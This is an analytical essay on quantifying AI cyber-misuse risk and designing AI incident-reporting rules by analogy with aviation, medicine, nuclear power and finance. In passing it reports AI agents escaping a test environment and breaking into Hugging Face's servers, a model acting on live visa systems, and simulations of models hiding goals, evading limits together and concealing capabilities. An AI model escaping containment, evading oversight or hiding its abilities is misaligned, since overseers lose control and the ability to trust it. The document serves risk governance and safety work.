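A capability score is only one input to a risk model. Two models with the same hacking score pose different risks if one is available only through a monitored service and anyone can download the other. The risk also falls when potential victims fix security flaws in their software, even though the score doesn't change.

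Most AI companies nevertheless set their safety thresholds by capability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed the companies' published frameworks and found that seven defined cyber thresholds this way, while Meta started from outcomes such as widespread fraud. One of the seven, Magic, set its threshold at a model that is "effective at real-world cyberoffense operations", for example by making it ten times cheaper to break into critical infrastructure. This threshold is fairly specific about the model's ability but gives no probability that anyone will attempt such an attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a framework with the same wording a score of 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical severity and probability.

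### A misuse scenario in three factors

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give a simple formula for turning a capability into a risk:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". In this invented case, a developer is about to release a model. In the scenario, criminals use it within a year to shut down a hospital group's computers. The shutdown delays treatment, and 25 patients die.

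| Estimate | Capability exists | Misused, if it exists | Harm, if misused | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 5% | 2% | 0.03% |
| Central | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| High | 80% | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| Central, after a test confirms the capability | 100% | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The central estimate is one attack per century, or an average of 0.25 deaths a year. If only the chance of misuse is uncertain, the yearly chance of an attack is between 0.25% and 2.5%. If all three factors are uncertain, it is between 0.03% and 12%, a 400-fold difference.

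Even if a perfect capability test showed the developer that the capability exists, the estimate would range from 0.1% to 15%, a factor of 150. Most of the uncertainty is about criminals and hospitals, which a benchmark does not measure.

### When the steps are linked

The formula allows for dependence between its factors because the second and third are conditional on what came before. Analysts make errors when they use an average in place of a conditional probability.

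Suppose the attack on the hospitals has three steps: getting into the network, avoiding detection and disabling the backups. The analysts think the skills the model showed in tests are as likely to work on real hospital systems as not. Each step succeeds 90% of the time if the skills carry over and 3% of the time if they do not. The average for each step is 46.5%, and multiplying the three averages gives 10%, the central estimate in the table.

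The correct figure is about 36%. There is a 50% chance that the skills carry over. If they do, all three steps succeed 73% of the time, and otherwise the attacker almost always fails. An attacker who has completed the first step probably has a model whose skills carry over, so the second step succeeds about 87% of the time, not 46.5%. The yearly risk is therefore 3.6%, not 1%.

Links can also lower the risk. If the people most likely to misuse a model are the least competent, an estimate based on the average criminal will be too high.

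*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent. This assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But correcting for every link is hard, because the number of possible pairs rises from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten, and analysts may have to guess the strength of each link.

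One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which factors influence which, with a conditional probability for each combination. In the hospital case, adding one factor for whether the model's skills carry over would correct the error. Networks with many factors are much harder to fill in, so it is better to keep their number small.

### Bands for severity and likelihood

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, rather than produce exact probabilities. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The severity bands cover deaths, financial losses, job losses, environmental damage and other harms, of which deaths are the easiest to compare.

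| Severity band | Deaths, at least | One of the paper's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | The September 11 attacks |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The gaps widen because Wisakanto and colleagues expect large harms to cascade through society. They calculated the limits by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55 and so on), which is a convenient way to set the steps but not evidence of how disasters grow.

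Each likelihood band except the lowest covers a factor of ten. The top band runs from certainty down to 1 in 10, the next from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in 100 million. The lowest band is for events less likely than 1 in a trillion, so the published table has no band for likelihoods between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

The hospital attack falls in severity band 2. Its central likelihood estimate of 1% lies on the border between two likelihood bands, and the range from 0.03% to 12% spans four of the nine. Bands make this uncertainty easier to state but do not reduce it. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the framework keeps the highest risk estimate. This is a sensible precaution for a safety review, but an insurer that used the results to set a premium would overestimate the average loss.

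### From benchmark results to probabilities

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) tests a way to derive the percentages in a risk model from AI benchmark results. It examines one step of a cyberattack on a large company, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way in creates and installs malware.

The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a hacking benchmark that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The times ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, cybersecurity experts assumed it was the hardest a model could solve, then estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts estimated alone, discussed their answers in groups and estimated again. The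 researchers averaged the second estimates without asking for a consensus.

The experts thought that the models of early 2025 raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 30–35% estimate no longer describes current models.

The disagreement between the experts is more informative than the averages. On the fourth task, the three remaining experts in one group gave 55–60%, while the two in the other gave 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that solving neat puzzles is weak evidence of how much a model would help in real attacks, where attackers have to solve many problems together. An experiment comparing attackers with and without the model might settle this, but a longer benchmark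 would not.

The study was small. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the questions. The experts had 15 minutes per task and saw the tasks in order of difficulty. Some said this order had slightly raised their estimates. Getting estimates for a whole risk model this way takes much more work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes models with tens of parameters, each estimated at five levels of capability. With 30 parameters, every expert would have to make 150 estimates and then revise them.

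### What the newer models have found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) gives the most detailed results. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, including the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, AI available at the time raised the estimated annual damage. The estimates were much higher still for AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks used.

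No single factor accounted for the increase. In some scenarios AI mainly allowed more attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. AI did not consistently help novices more than experts. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

Nine human experts assessed one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts produced estimates on a larger scale. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans', but they often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers and were more confident, a worrying combination in a safety estimate. The 2026 workshop also raised the problem of circularity, since the AI systems supplying the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

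Several newer papers contribute more to the methods than to the estimates. The January 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues uses phishing to show how a Bayesian network could combine evidence about attackers, defences and AI, but does not propose a definitive threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses one formula for cyberattacks and biological weapons, multiplying the number of attacks per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. For biology it works through only the chance of success, so it does not give an expected number of casualties. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, want to express biological risk in something like expected casualties per incident, which would at least give test results a unit that people outside the field understand.

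### What 1,000 harmless deployments prove

Incident records could eventually replace some of this guesswork, but how much depends on what the register counts. In another invented case, a company installs an AI agent at 1,000 client firms to tidy their file storage, and after a year no client has lost any data.

If each of the company's 1,000 clients had a 0.3% chance of losing data, the chance that none would lose any is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. A record of no losses therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower rates, so the company cannot conclude that the risk is zero. If it expanded to 100,000 clients, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300 losses a year. The upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so the company would need about three million clients with no losses to show that the rate is below one in a million.

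A register that records only harm allows no further analysis. Suppose the company also recorded near misses, and at 20 clients an approval check had stopped the agent from deleting live files. The company then tests the check by staging 500 such deletions, and the check misses ten, or 2%.

chance of a dangerous attempt × chance that the check fails = 2% × 2% = 0.04%

This is one loss per 2,500 clients, far below the 0.3% limit. Both percentages come from small samples, but even multiplying the upper ends of their 95% ranges (about 3.1% and 3.7%) gives only about 0.11%.

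The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every route to data loss passes through an attempted deletion. If the agent can also corrupt files without deleting them, the near misses reveal nothing about that danger.
- The check works as well on real deletions as on staged ones. This is the old question of whether caught errors resemble missed ones.
- Clients recorded all the near misses.

The year without harm provides partial evidence about the last assumption. If clients recorded only one near miss in ten, as hospitals often do with harmful events, there were actually 200 near misses, and the estimated rate rises to 0.4%. At that rate, the company should have expected four losses and had less than a 2% chance of seeing none. Either reporting was better than that, the check works better than the test suggested, or some clients lost data without reporting it.

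Both calculations also treat the 1,000 clients as separate trials of the same thing. If they all use the agent in the same way, they are closer to one trial repeated 1,000 times, and a client with a different storage system could be the first to lose its files. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes, for vision systems that detect people on railway tracks, that a measured failure rate applies only to the environment it refers to. The company would have to restart at least part of its count whenever it changed the model.

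### Is it worth putting numbers on AI risk?

Critics have good reasons to distrust these figures, the most basic being that data are sparse. Insurers can check a flood risk model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented, according to the 2026 workshop report. Elicitation uses opinion in place of the missing data. *Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests combining imagined scenarios with a standard insurance model, which estimates how often losses occur and how large each one is. This makes the reasoning more disciplined, but the model still needs a source for its frequency estimates.

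Attackers also learn, which breaks the assumption of separate, identical trials. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing gang whose first 100 failures help it design attempt 101. If each attempt has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 10%. If the chance starts at 1 in 1,000 but doubles after every 20 attempts, the probability is 46%. Analysts can build learning into a model, or simulate attackers and defenders responding to each other, but they have to estimate how fast each side learns.

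AI models change faster than anyone can update the risk estimates. The usual response is to maintain a risk model over time, issuing a new version whenever capabilities or defences change. This is right in principle, but workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

The opacity of AI models matters more for loss of control than for misuse. Many of the important steps in misuse happen outside the model, in hospital networks or criminal groups, where analysts can study them. With loss of control, the main uncertainty is the model's own behaviour. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether early warning behaviours predict later failures in contained simulations, because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. The simulations include models that hide secondary goals and groups of models that evade limits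 together. Successful predictions would be useful evidence, though a model may behave differently outside the simulation.

The remaining complaint is false precision, since a figure such as 1% looks like knowledge even when it is the product of three guesses. Wisakanto and colleagues reply that bands and written assumptions are better than calling a risk "plausible", because they let other people identify the step they dispute. Jackson and colleagues recommend varying each input to see how much the result changes, and building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but rank the same safeguard as most helpful, the ranking may still be useful. Agreement means less if all the models rely on the same experts or omit the same links.

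These replies are convincing for comparing safeguards, but not for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. In the hospital scenario, a safeguard that halves misuse halves the risk, whether that risk is 0.03% or 12%, so the developer can compare safeguards without knowing the true figure. The release decision depends on the figure itself. An estimate built from a few chosen scenarios also leaves out all the others, so it is better evidence that a risk is too high than that it is acceptable.

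### Why guarantees are the harder half

A deterministic test would avoid the argument about probabilities. Touzet and colleagues contend that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove it is. They say other industries do this, but that overstates what those industries achieve. An airliner that can climb after an engine failure has passed a test for one specified fault, and regulators still accept a small chance of a crash. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, provides only "maximum reasonable assurance".

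Touzet and colleagues give three reasons why even that more modest guarantee is difficult for AI. First, engineers need a short, stable list of severe faults, but a general-purpose model has countless uses and can gain abilities that nobody predicted. Second, they need a fixed boundary, but a model may find a way around a rule, as the agents in the July break-in did. Third, they need to test the safeguards, but nobody can stage a real loss of control to see whether they hold.

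These difficulties apply mainly to the model itself, not to the safeguards around it. Touzet and colleagues want research into provably safe systems and better methods for reading a model's internal workings, which might let engineers verify that it is safe. They also warn that probabilistic estimates may be getting worse by the time a model could do extreme harm and hard guarantees become necessary, because the model may then be solving every benchmark or deliberately hiding what it can do.

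## What the sectors have in common, where they differ and when an analogy holds

A regulator needs less information to write a reporting rule than an engineer needs to build a risk model. The NTSB, the US crash investigator, can require airlines to report every in-flight fire without knowing how likely one is. Most of the probabilities in AI risk models are still guesses, so reporting rules are more promising to borrow from other sectors than risk models are. Whether a borrowed rule would work for AI depends on why it worked in its original sector.

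### Four sets of rules side by side

The four sectors use different terms, but their reporting rules are similar in several ways. Each sector requires at least one kind of event to be reported even if it caused no harm: an aircraft fire that the crew put out, a dangerous malfunction in a medical device, a broken containment hatch at a reactor, or an intrusion at a bank that may have exposed data. Aviation, nuclear and financial regulators also accept a short notice first and an explanation later. In all four sectors, the law specifies in advance who must report.

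The table uses American rules, except for finance, where it mainly uses the EU's DORA.

| | Aviation | Medicine | Nuclear power | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | An accident, or a listed malfunction such as a fire in flight | A serious and unexpected drug reaction; a death, injury or dangerous malfunction involving a device | An emergency, an unplanned shutdown, or the loss of a barrier or safety function | A disruption that crosses two thresholds, or a malicious intrusion that may lose data |
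| Do near misses count? | Yes; some are compulsory and the rest voluntary | For devices, yes; for drugs, mostly no | Yes, no trigger requires harm | Partly; an intrusion counts before anyone finds a loss |
| Who investigates? | An independent agency | The manufacturer or hospital, while the regulator looks for patterns | The operator and its regulator | The firm, under its supervisor |
| What protects the reporter? | Confidentiality and a limited waiver of penalties | A drug report is not an admission that the product caused harm | Industry plant reviews are private, but event reports are public | Supervisors publish only combined figures |
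| What does the rule miss? | Dangers that nobody listed or volunteered | Harm that nobody connects with the treatment | Harm that occurs while every safeguard works | Unfair decisions by systems that run normally; one fault spread thinly over many firms |

How much protection a sector gives people who report problems probably depends partly on whether anyone else could discover the problem. A pilot who misreads a chart may be the only person who knows, and aviation offers her confidentiality and a waiver. Several people at a nuclear plant will see a broken hatch, and inspectors work on site, so the regulator can rely more on requiring reports. AI incidents include both kinds, so an AI rule may need both to protect reporters and to require reports.

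### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim began with 22 industries and kept nine that had well-documented public information about their reporting systems and at least two kinds of reporter. The nine are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They described reporting systems along seven dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the ASRS, NASA's confidential system for aviation workers, and to California's SB 53, which was not yet law when they did their review.

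| Dimension | Options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or governments; to a company, a database or a government | Aviation workers, to an agency that cannot punish them | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety, plus security breaches that injure someone |
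| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Everything short of an accident | Harm events, plus some deception by models |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, and NASA then removes the names | Confidential; the state knows who reported |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, investigation or regulatory action | Warnings to whoever can fix the problem, and a public database | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |

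The goal of SB 53 is the most debatable entry. Compulsory reports to the state usually serve accountability. A yearly summary with the names removed is more useful for learning, although publishing only once a year is slow for that purpose.

Proposals for AI reporting often leave these choices open. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles and reports on the subject, most from before 2024, and only three covered all seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity and 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be compulsory, both of which an engineer would want to know when deciding whether to report a mistake.

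Wei and Heim found that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability. In the industries they studied, companies usually sent compulsory reports to regulators, while agencies without regulatory powers generally ran the systems meant for learning. Fear of fines is one reason to keep regulators out of voluntary reporting. Another, according to Wei and Heim, is that a regulator may not want to hear about problems that make it look bad.

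Even a well-designed voluntary system can fail. The US railway regulator set up a confidential system inspired by the ASRS and also had NASA run it. Only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim think the ASRS succeeded in large part because the FAA, the aviation regulator, involved the industry early. They doubt that AI developers would be easier to persuade than railways, because developers compete closely and dislike sharing details of their models. Developers also have almost no labour unions, which help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes.

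Wei and Heim suggest separate reporting channels for users, employees and companies, with a way to pass information between them, because these groups know different things. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Similarly, a patient who gets bad advice from a health app would probably complain to the app's owner, which may not have built the model.

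Having several reporting channels could confuse people who only want to report a problem once. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center addresses this by taking reports of ecological damage, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single contact point and forwarding each to the right agency.

### Compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports

Dixon and Frase (2024) reach a similar conclusion from healthcare, transport and cybersecurity in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Under their proposal, companies would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily, and members of the public could report harm themselves. All reports would use the same set of categories. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents, perhaps using automatic records like those from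 an aircraft's flight recorder.

Their most striking evidence for compulsory reporting comes from New York, where hospitals reported 11,028 adverse events to the state's compulsory system between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, the Joint Commission's voluntary national system received 176 reports from the state, about 1.6% as many. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of compulsory reporting, because the Joint Commission asked only about sentinel events, which are among the most severe.

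A comparison from road safety has the same weakness. The US road safety agency investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver-assistance systems. After it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, it recorded 522 in less than two years. The first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports, and the number of such cars was growing. Mandatory reporting surely raised the count, but we can't tell by how much from either pair of figures.

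The evidence that reports prevented harm is weaker. New York used its register to write new protocols for preventing surgery on the wrong patient or body part. Such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but a drop that small could be due to chance.

Dixon and Frase also want CSET's proposed investigator both to find root causes and to "keep AI actors accountable". Aviation separates these two jobs, and combining them would create the conflict that Wei and Heim describe.

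The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, describes an easier way to connect the channels. Health authorities and other regulators could add standard AI codes to the forms they already use. A code for the model involved would let an analyst match a hospital's report with a bank's report on the same model. The participants also warned that companies forced to report may send poor reports just to comply, which is a reason to keep the compulsory form short.

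### The Hugging Face break-in under four rules

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test and got into Hugging Face's servers. The closest rule from each sector would have led to a different response, so much depends on which sector a lawmaker copies.

| Closest rule | What it would have required | What somebody would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation: notification to the NTSB | Immediate notice from OpenAI, preserved logs and probably an independent investigation | Whether the break-in was the equivalent of an accident, or did more than $25,000 of damage to others |
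| Medicine: the FDA's malfunction rule | No report if "serious injury" keeps its ordinary meaning; a report within 30 days if theft of data counts | Which harm takes the place of injury |
| Nuclear power: loss of a safety barrier | A call from OpenAI within eight hours and a written explanation within 60 days | Whether the isolation of a test environment is a safety barrier |
| Finance: DORA's intrusion rule | Notice from Hugging Face within about a day; nothing from OpenAI | Whether to treat Hugging Face like a financial firm |

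The nuclear answer relies on the closest analogy. The test environment had one definite function, to contain the agents, and they escaped. The eight hours would have started when OpenAI discovered the escape, days after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. The same reading would cover the visa applications involving Anthropic's model, which also acted on a live system outside its test.

Aviation's rule is much harder to apply. If the AI model is treated as the aircraft, the break-in was not an accident in aviation's sense, because the model was undamaged. The entry on damage to other people's property fits better, but somebody would have to estimate the cost of Hugging Face's clean-up. To call the event a serious incident, an investigator would have to judge how close the agents came to doing something worse. A lawmaker might still prefer aviation's rule, because it is the only one that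 brings in an investigator independent of both the company and the regulator.

Medicine's rules are the most lenient in this case. An unreleased model under test resembles a drug in a clinical trial, but the trial rule also requires a serious medical outcome, and nobody was hurt. The FDA's recurrence test would require a report only if lawmakers replaced injury with another harm, and their choice of harm would then matter far more than the medical precedent.

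DORA puts the reporting duty on the victim, which would presumably have treated the intrusion as malicious because it could not yet have known that no person had ordered it. American banks must similarly notify their regulator of cyber incidents within 36 hours, as Dixon and Frase note. Such a notice would probably have come first, but the victim could not have named OpenAI in it.

Someone who thinks OpenAI should have had to report can therefore cite the practice in nuclear power, and someone who disagrees can cite the practice in medicine, which is also a safety-critical industry.

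### The argument in three premises

An argument for borrowing a rule is easier to check when its premises are written out:

1. The rule worked in the sector it comes from.
2. It worked because certain conditions held there.
3. AI meets those conditions.

If all three are true, the rule will probably work for AI.

People often assume that a safety measure worked in the sector it came from. Even in aviation, better aircraft may account for part of the improvement in safety. It helps to ask what the measure was supposed to do. There is good evidence that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects warnings, since it has received more than two million reports, but weaker evidence about how many crashes those warnings prevented.

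The second premise is usually the hardest to establish, because a successful sector has many features and any of them might explain its success. A failed attempt to copy the sector can narrow down the possibilities. The railway system had NASA's involvement and confidentiality, but few companies were willing to take part, so NASA's involvement and confidentiality were evidently not enough.

For the third premise, six conditions cover most of what the four sectors' rules rely on.

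| Condition | A rule that relies on it | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded use | The FDA's test for unexpected reactions, which needs a label | Single-purpose products can; general-purpose models do not |
| Countable exposure | Failure rates per flight hour | Developers have logs, but nobody has agreed on the unit to count |
| An identifiable operator | Any compulsory report | Yes if the developer runs the model; often no if anyone can download it |
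| Observable barriers | The nuclear rule on degraded barriers | Yes for test isolation and access to weights; no for trained behaviour |
| Agreed harms | Banks' loss thresholds | Yes for deaths and money; no for loss of dignity or dependence on a chatbot |
| Willing reporters | The ASRS | Doubtful |

The condition about operators is becoming harder to meet. Ansari points out that there is no shared monitoring when a customer runs a downloaded model on its own machine. Even with a commercial service, the signs of an incident may be split among the developer, a cloud provider and the company that built the product. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that none of them can see every sign of harm.

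No rule needs all six conditions, so a difference between AI and another sector matters to a rule only if it removes a condition that the rule relies on. For example, AI has too many uses to list, which is a serious objection to copying drug labels but almost irrelevant to a rule about agents escaping from a test.

The nuclear barrier rule does fairly well on this test when applied to frontier AI developers. Its reports help the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, find weakened plants, although nobody can show how many accidents this has prevented. The rule works because operators know which equipment must function, the NRC knows every operator, and at least two inspectors at each plant make faults hard to hide. The first two conditions also hold for the test environments of a handful of AI companies, but the third does not. A government that copied the rule without the inspectors would omit part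 of what probably made it work.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a weaker analogy for AI, because AI engineers have no licences to protect and have so few colleagues that anonymous reporters would be easier to identify. A similar system for AI would probably receive fewer reports, but they would still be worth accepting.

Ortega argues from the number of people who could die but skips the second premise, and for aviation the similarity is also weak. The deadliest accident that Ortega cites, the 1977 collision of two aircraft on Tenerife, killed 583 people. A single aviation event has killed thousands only if the attacks of 11 September 2001 count, and accident reporting is meant for malfunctions and mistakes, not hijackings.

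### What the nuclear analogy can teach

The most heavily used analogy is with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They fall into four areas:

- the early years of a powerful technology
- security and rivalry between states
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within one country.

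Proposals for incident reporting belong to the last of these, which is relatively new and, in Hatz's judgement, quite optimistic.

Critics reply that the technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI's dangers have also not produced agreement comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

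Most of these are strong objections to a treaty but weak ones to a domestic reporting rule. An inspector may be unable to find a secret AI project in a rival country, but California regulators know where OpenAI is based. A developer can also report that an agent escaped from a test without agreeing with the state about the risk that AI ends civilisation.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where the two cases differ. It can supply vocabulary, as when writers adapt the theory of nuclear deterrence to describe rival states that could sabotage each other's AI projects. It can make ambitious ideas respectable again, since serious people in the 1940s proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The points where an analogy fails can also be instructive. Comparing AI chips with uranium, for example, shows that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive,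 and that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear counterpart, so controls on hardware may not be enough.

This is right, but it only partly answers the critics. They mainly deny that governments can copy nuclear institutions, and Hatz largely accepts that they cannot copy them directly. A warning from history also needs the same three premises as a recommendation. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed. The Soviet Union thought the plan would lock in the American lead, and several writers conclude that an AI agreement will fail too if it locks in one country's lead. Others in Hatz's review also blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The warning is therefore less certain than it sounds, because it rests on one failure with at least five possible causes.

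The review also cannot show how often the analogy is useful, because it included only works that used nuclear history and made recommendations about AI. It would miss a scholar who looked at nuclear history, found nothing relevant and so did not write about it. Hatz notes that strong criticism of one popular proposal, an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, has appeared in magazines and newspapers, which the search did not target.

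### Whether combining sectors helps

If no single sector fits, lawmakers can combine parts of several, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) does. A combination can cover more than any of its parts. In the Hugging Face case, a nuclear-style rule would have required OpenAI to report that its isolation had failed, and a DORA-style rule would have required Hugging Face to report an intruder. An office that received both reports could have matched them.

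The parts can also conflict, most obviously over blame. In a hypothetical case, an engineer switches off a safety filter for a test and forgets to restore it, and AI agents then access a customer's files. If she reports this under rules like the ASRS's, the agency that receives her report removes her name and has no power to punish her. If she reports it under rules like a bank supervisor's, the regulator can take action against her employer, which can then discipline her. The customer may also sue and ask the court for the report. Keeping the report out of court makes other engineers more likely to report their mistakes, but it may deprive the customer of the best evidence.

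Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which makes a duty to report less useful. The Future Society adds that companies may fear accusations of collusion under competition law if they share safety information with rivals.

Aviation manages the conflict by deciding in advance which reports to protect, and the ASRS's protection does not extend to accidents. An AI law could similarly protect reports of near misses and leave harm events to the ordinary courts. But the engineer in the example would then not know whether she was protected until she knew whether the agents had opened the customer's files. It would help her more if protection depended on the facts known when she reported rather than on what investigators found later.

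Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, object to regulating AI by analogy at all. They describe an "analogy trap" in which lawmakers treat AI as a product, then as infrastructure, then as a platform. Each comparison brings its own rules, and the result is an incoherent patchwork. American law has done something similar with Bitcoin, treating it as property for tax purposes and as a commodity in the markets. The complaint is fair, though a patchwork can be tolerable if each set of rules covers a separate problem. Their alternative is to treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, states and companies, and to limit its power with checks and balances. This is also an analogy, taken from constitutional law, and would have to pass the same tests.

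A wider choice of sectors also makes it easier to pick precedents that support a conclusion already reached. An author can cite nuclear reactors to argue for strict rules or the early internet to argue for light ones. Wei and Heim publish their selection criteria, which helps, but criteria can also bias the result. Theirs require good public documentation, which favours systems that somebody thought worth documenting, and their nine industries do not include finance.

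The best protection is to look for failed copies as well as famous successes. Someone who studied only aviation would learn that NASA has collected two million reports, but not that 777 railway companies declined to send it any.
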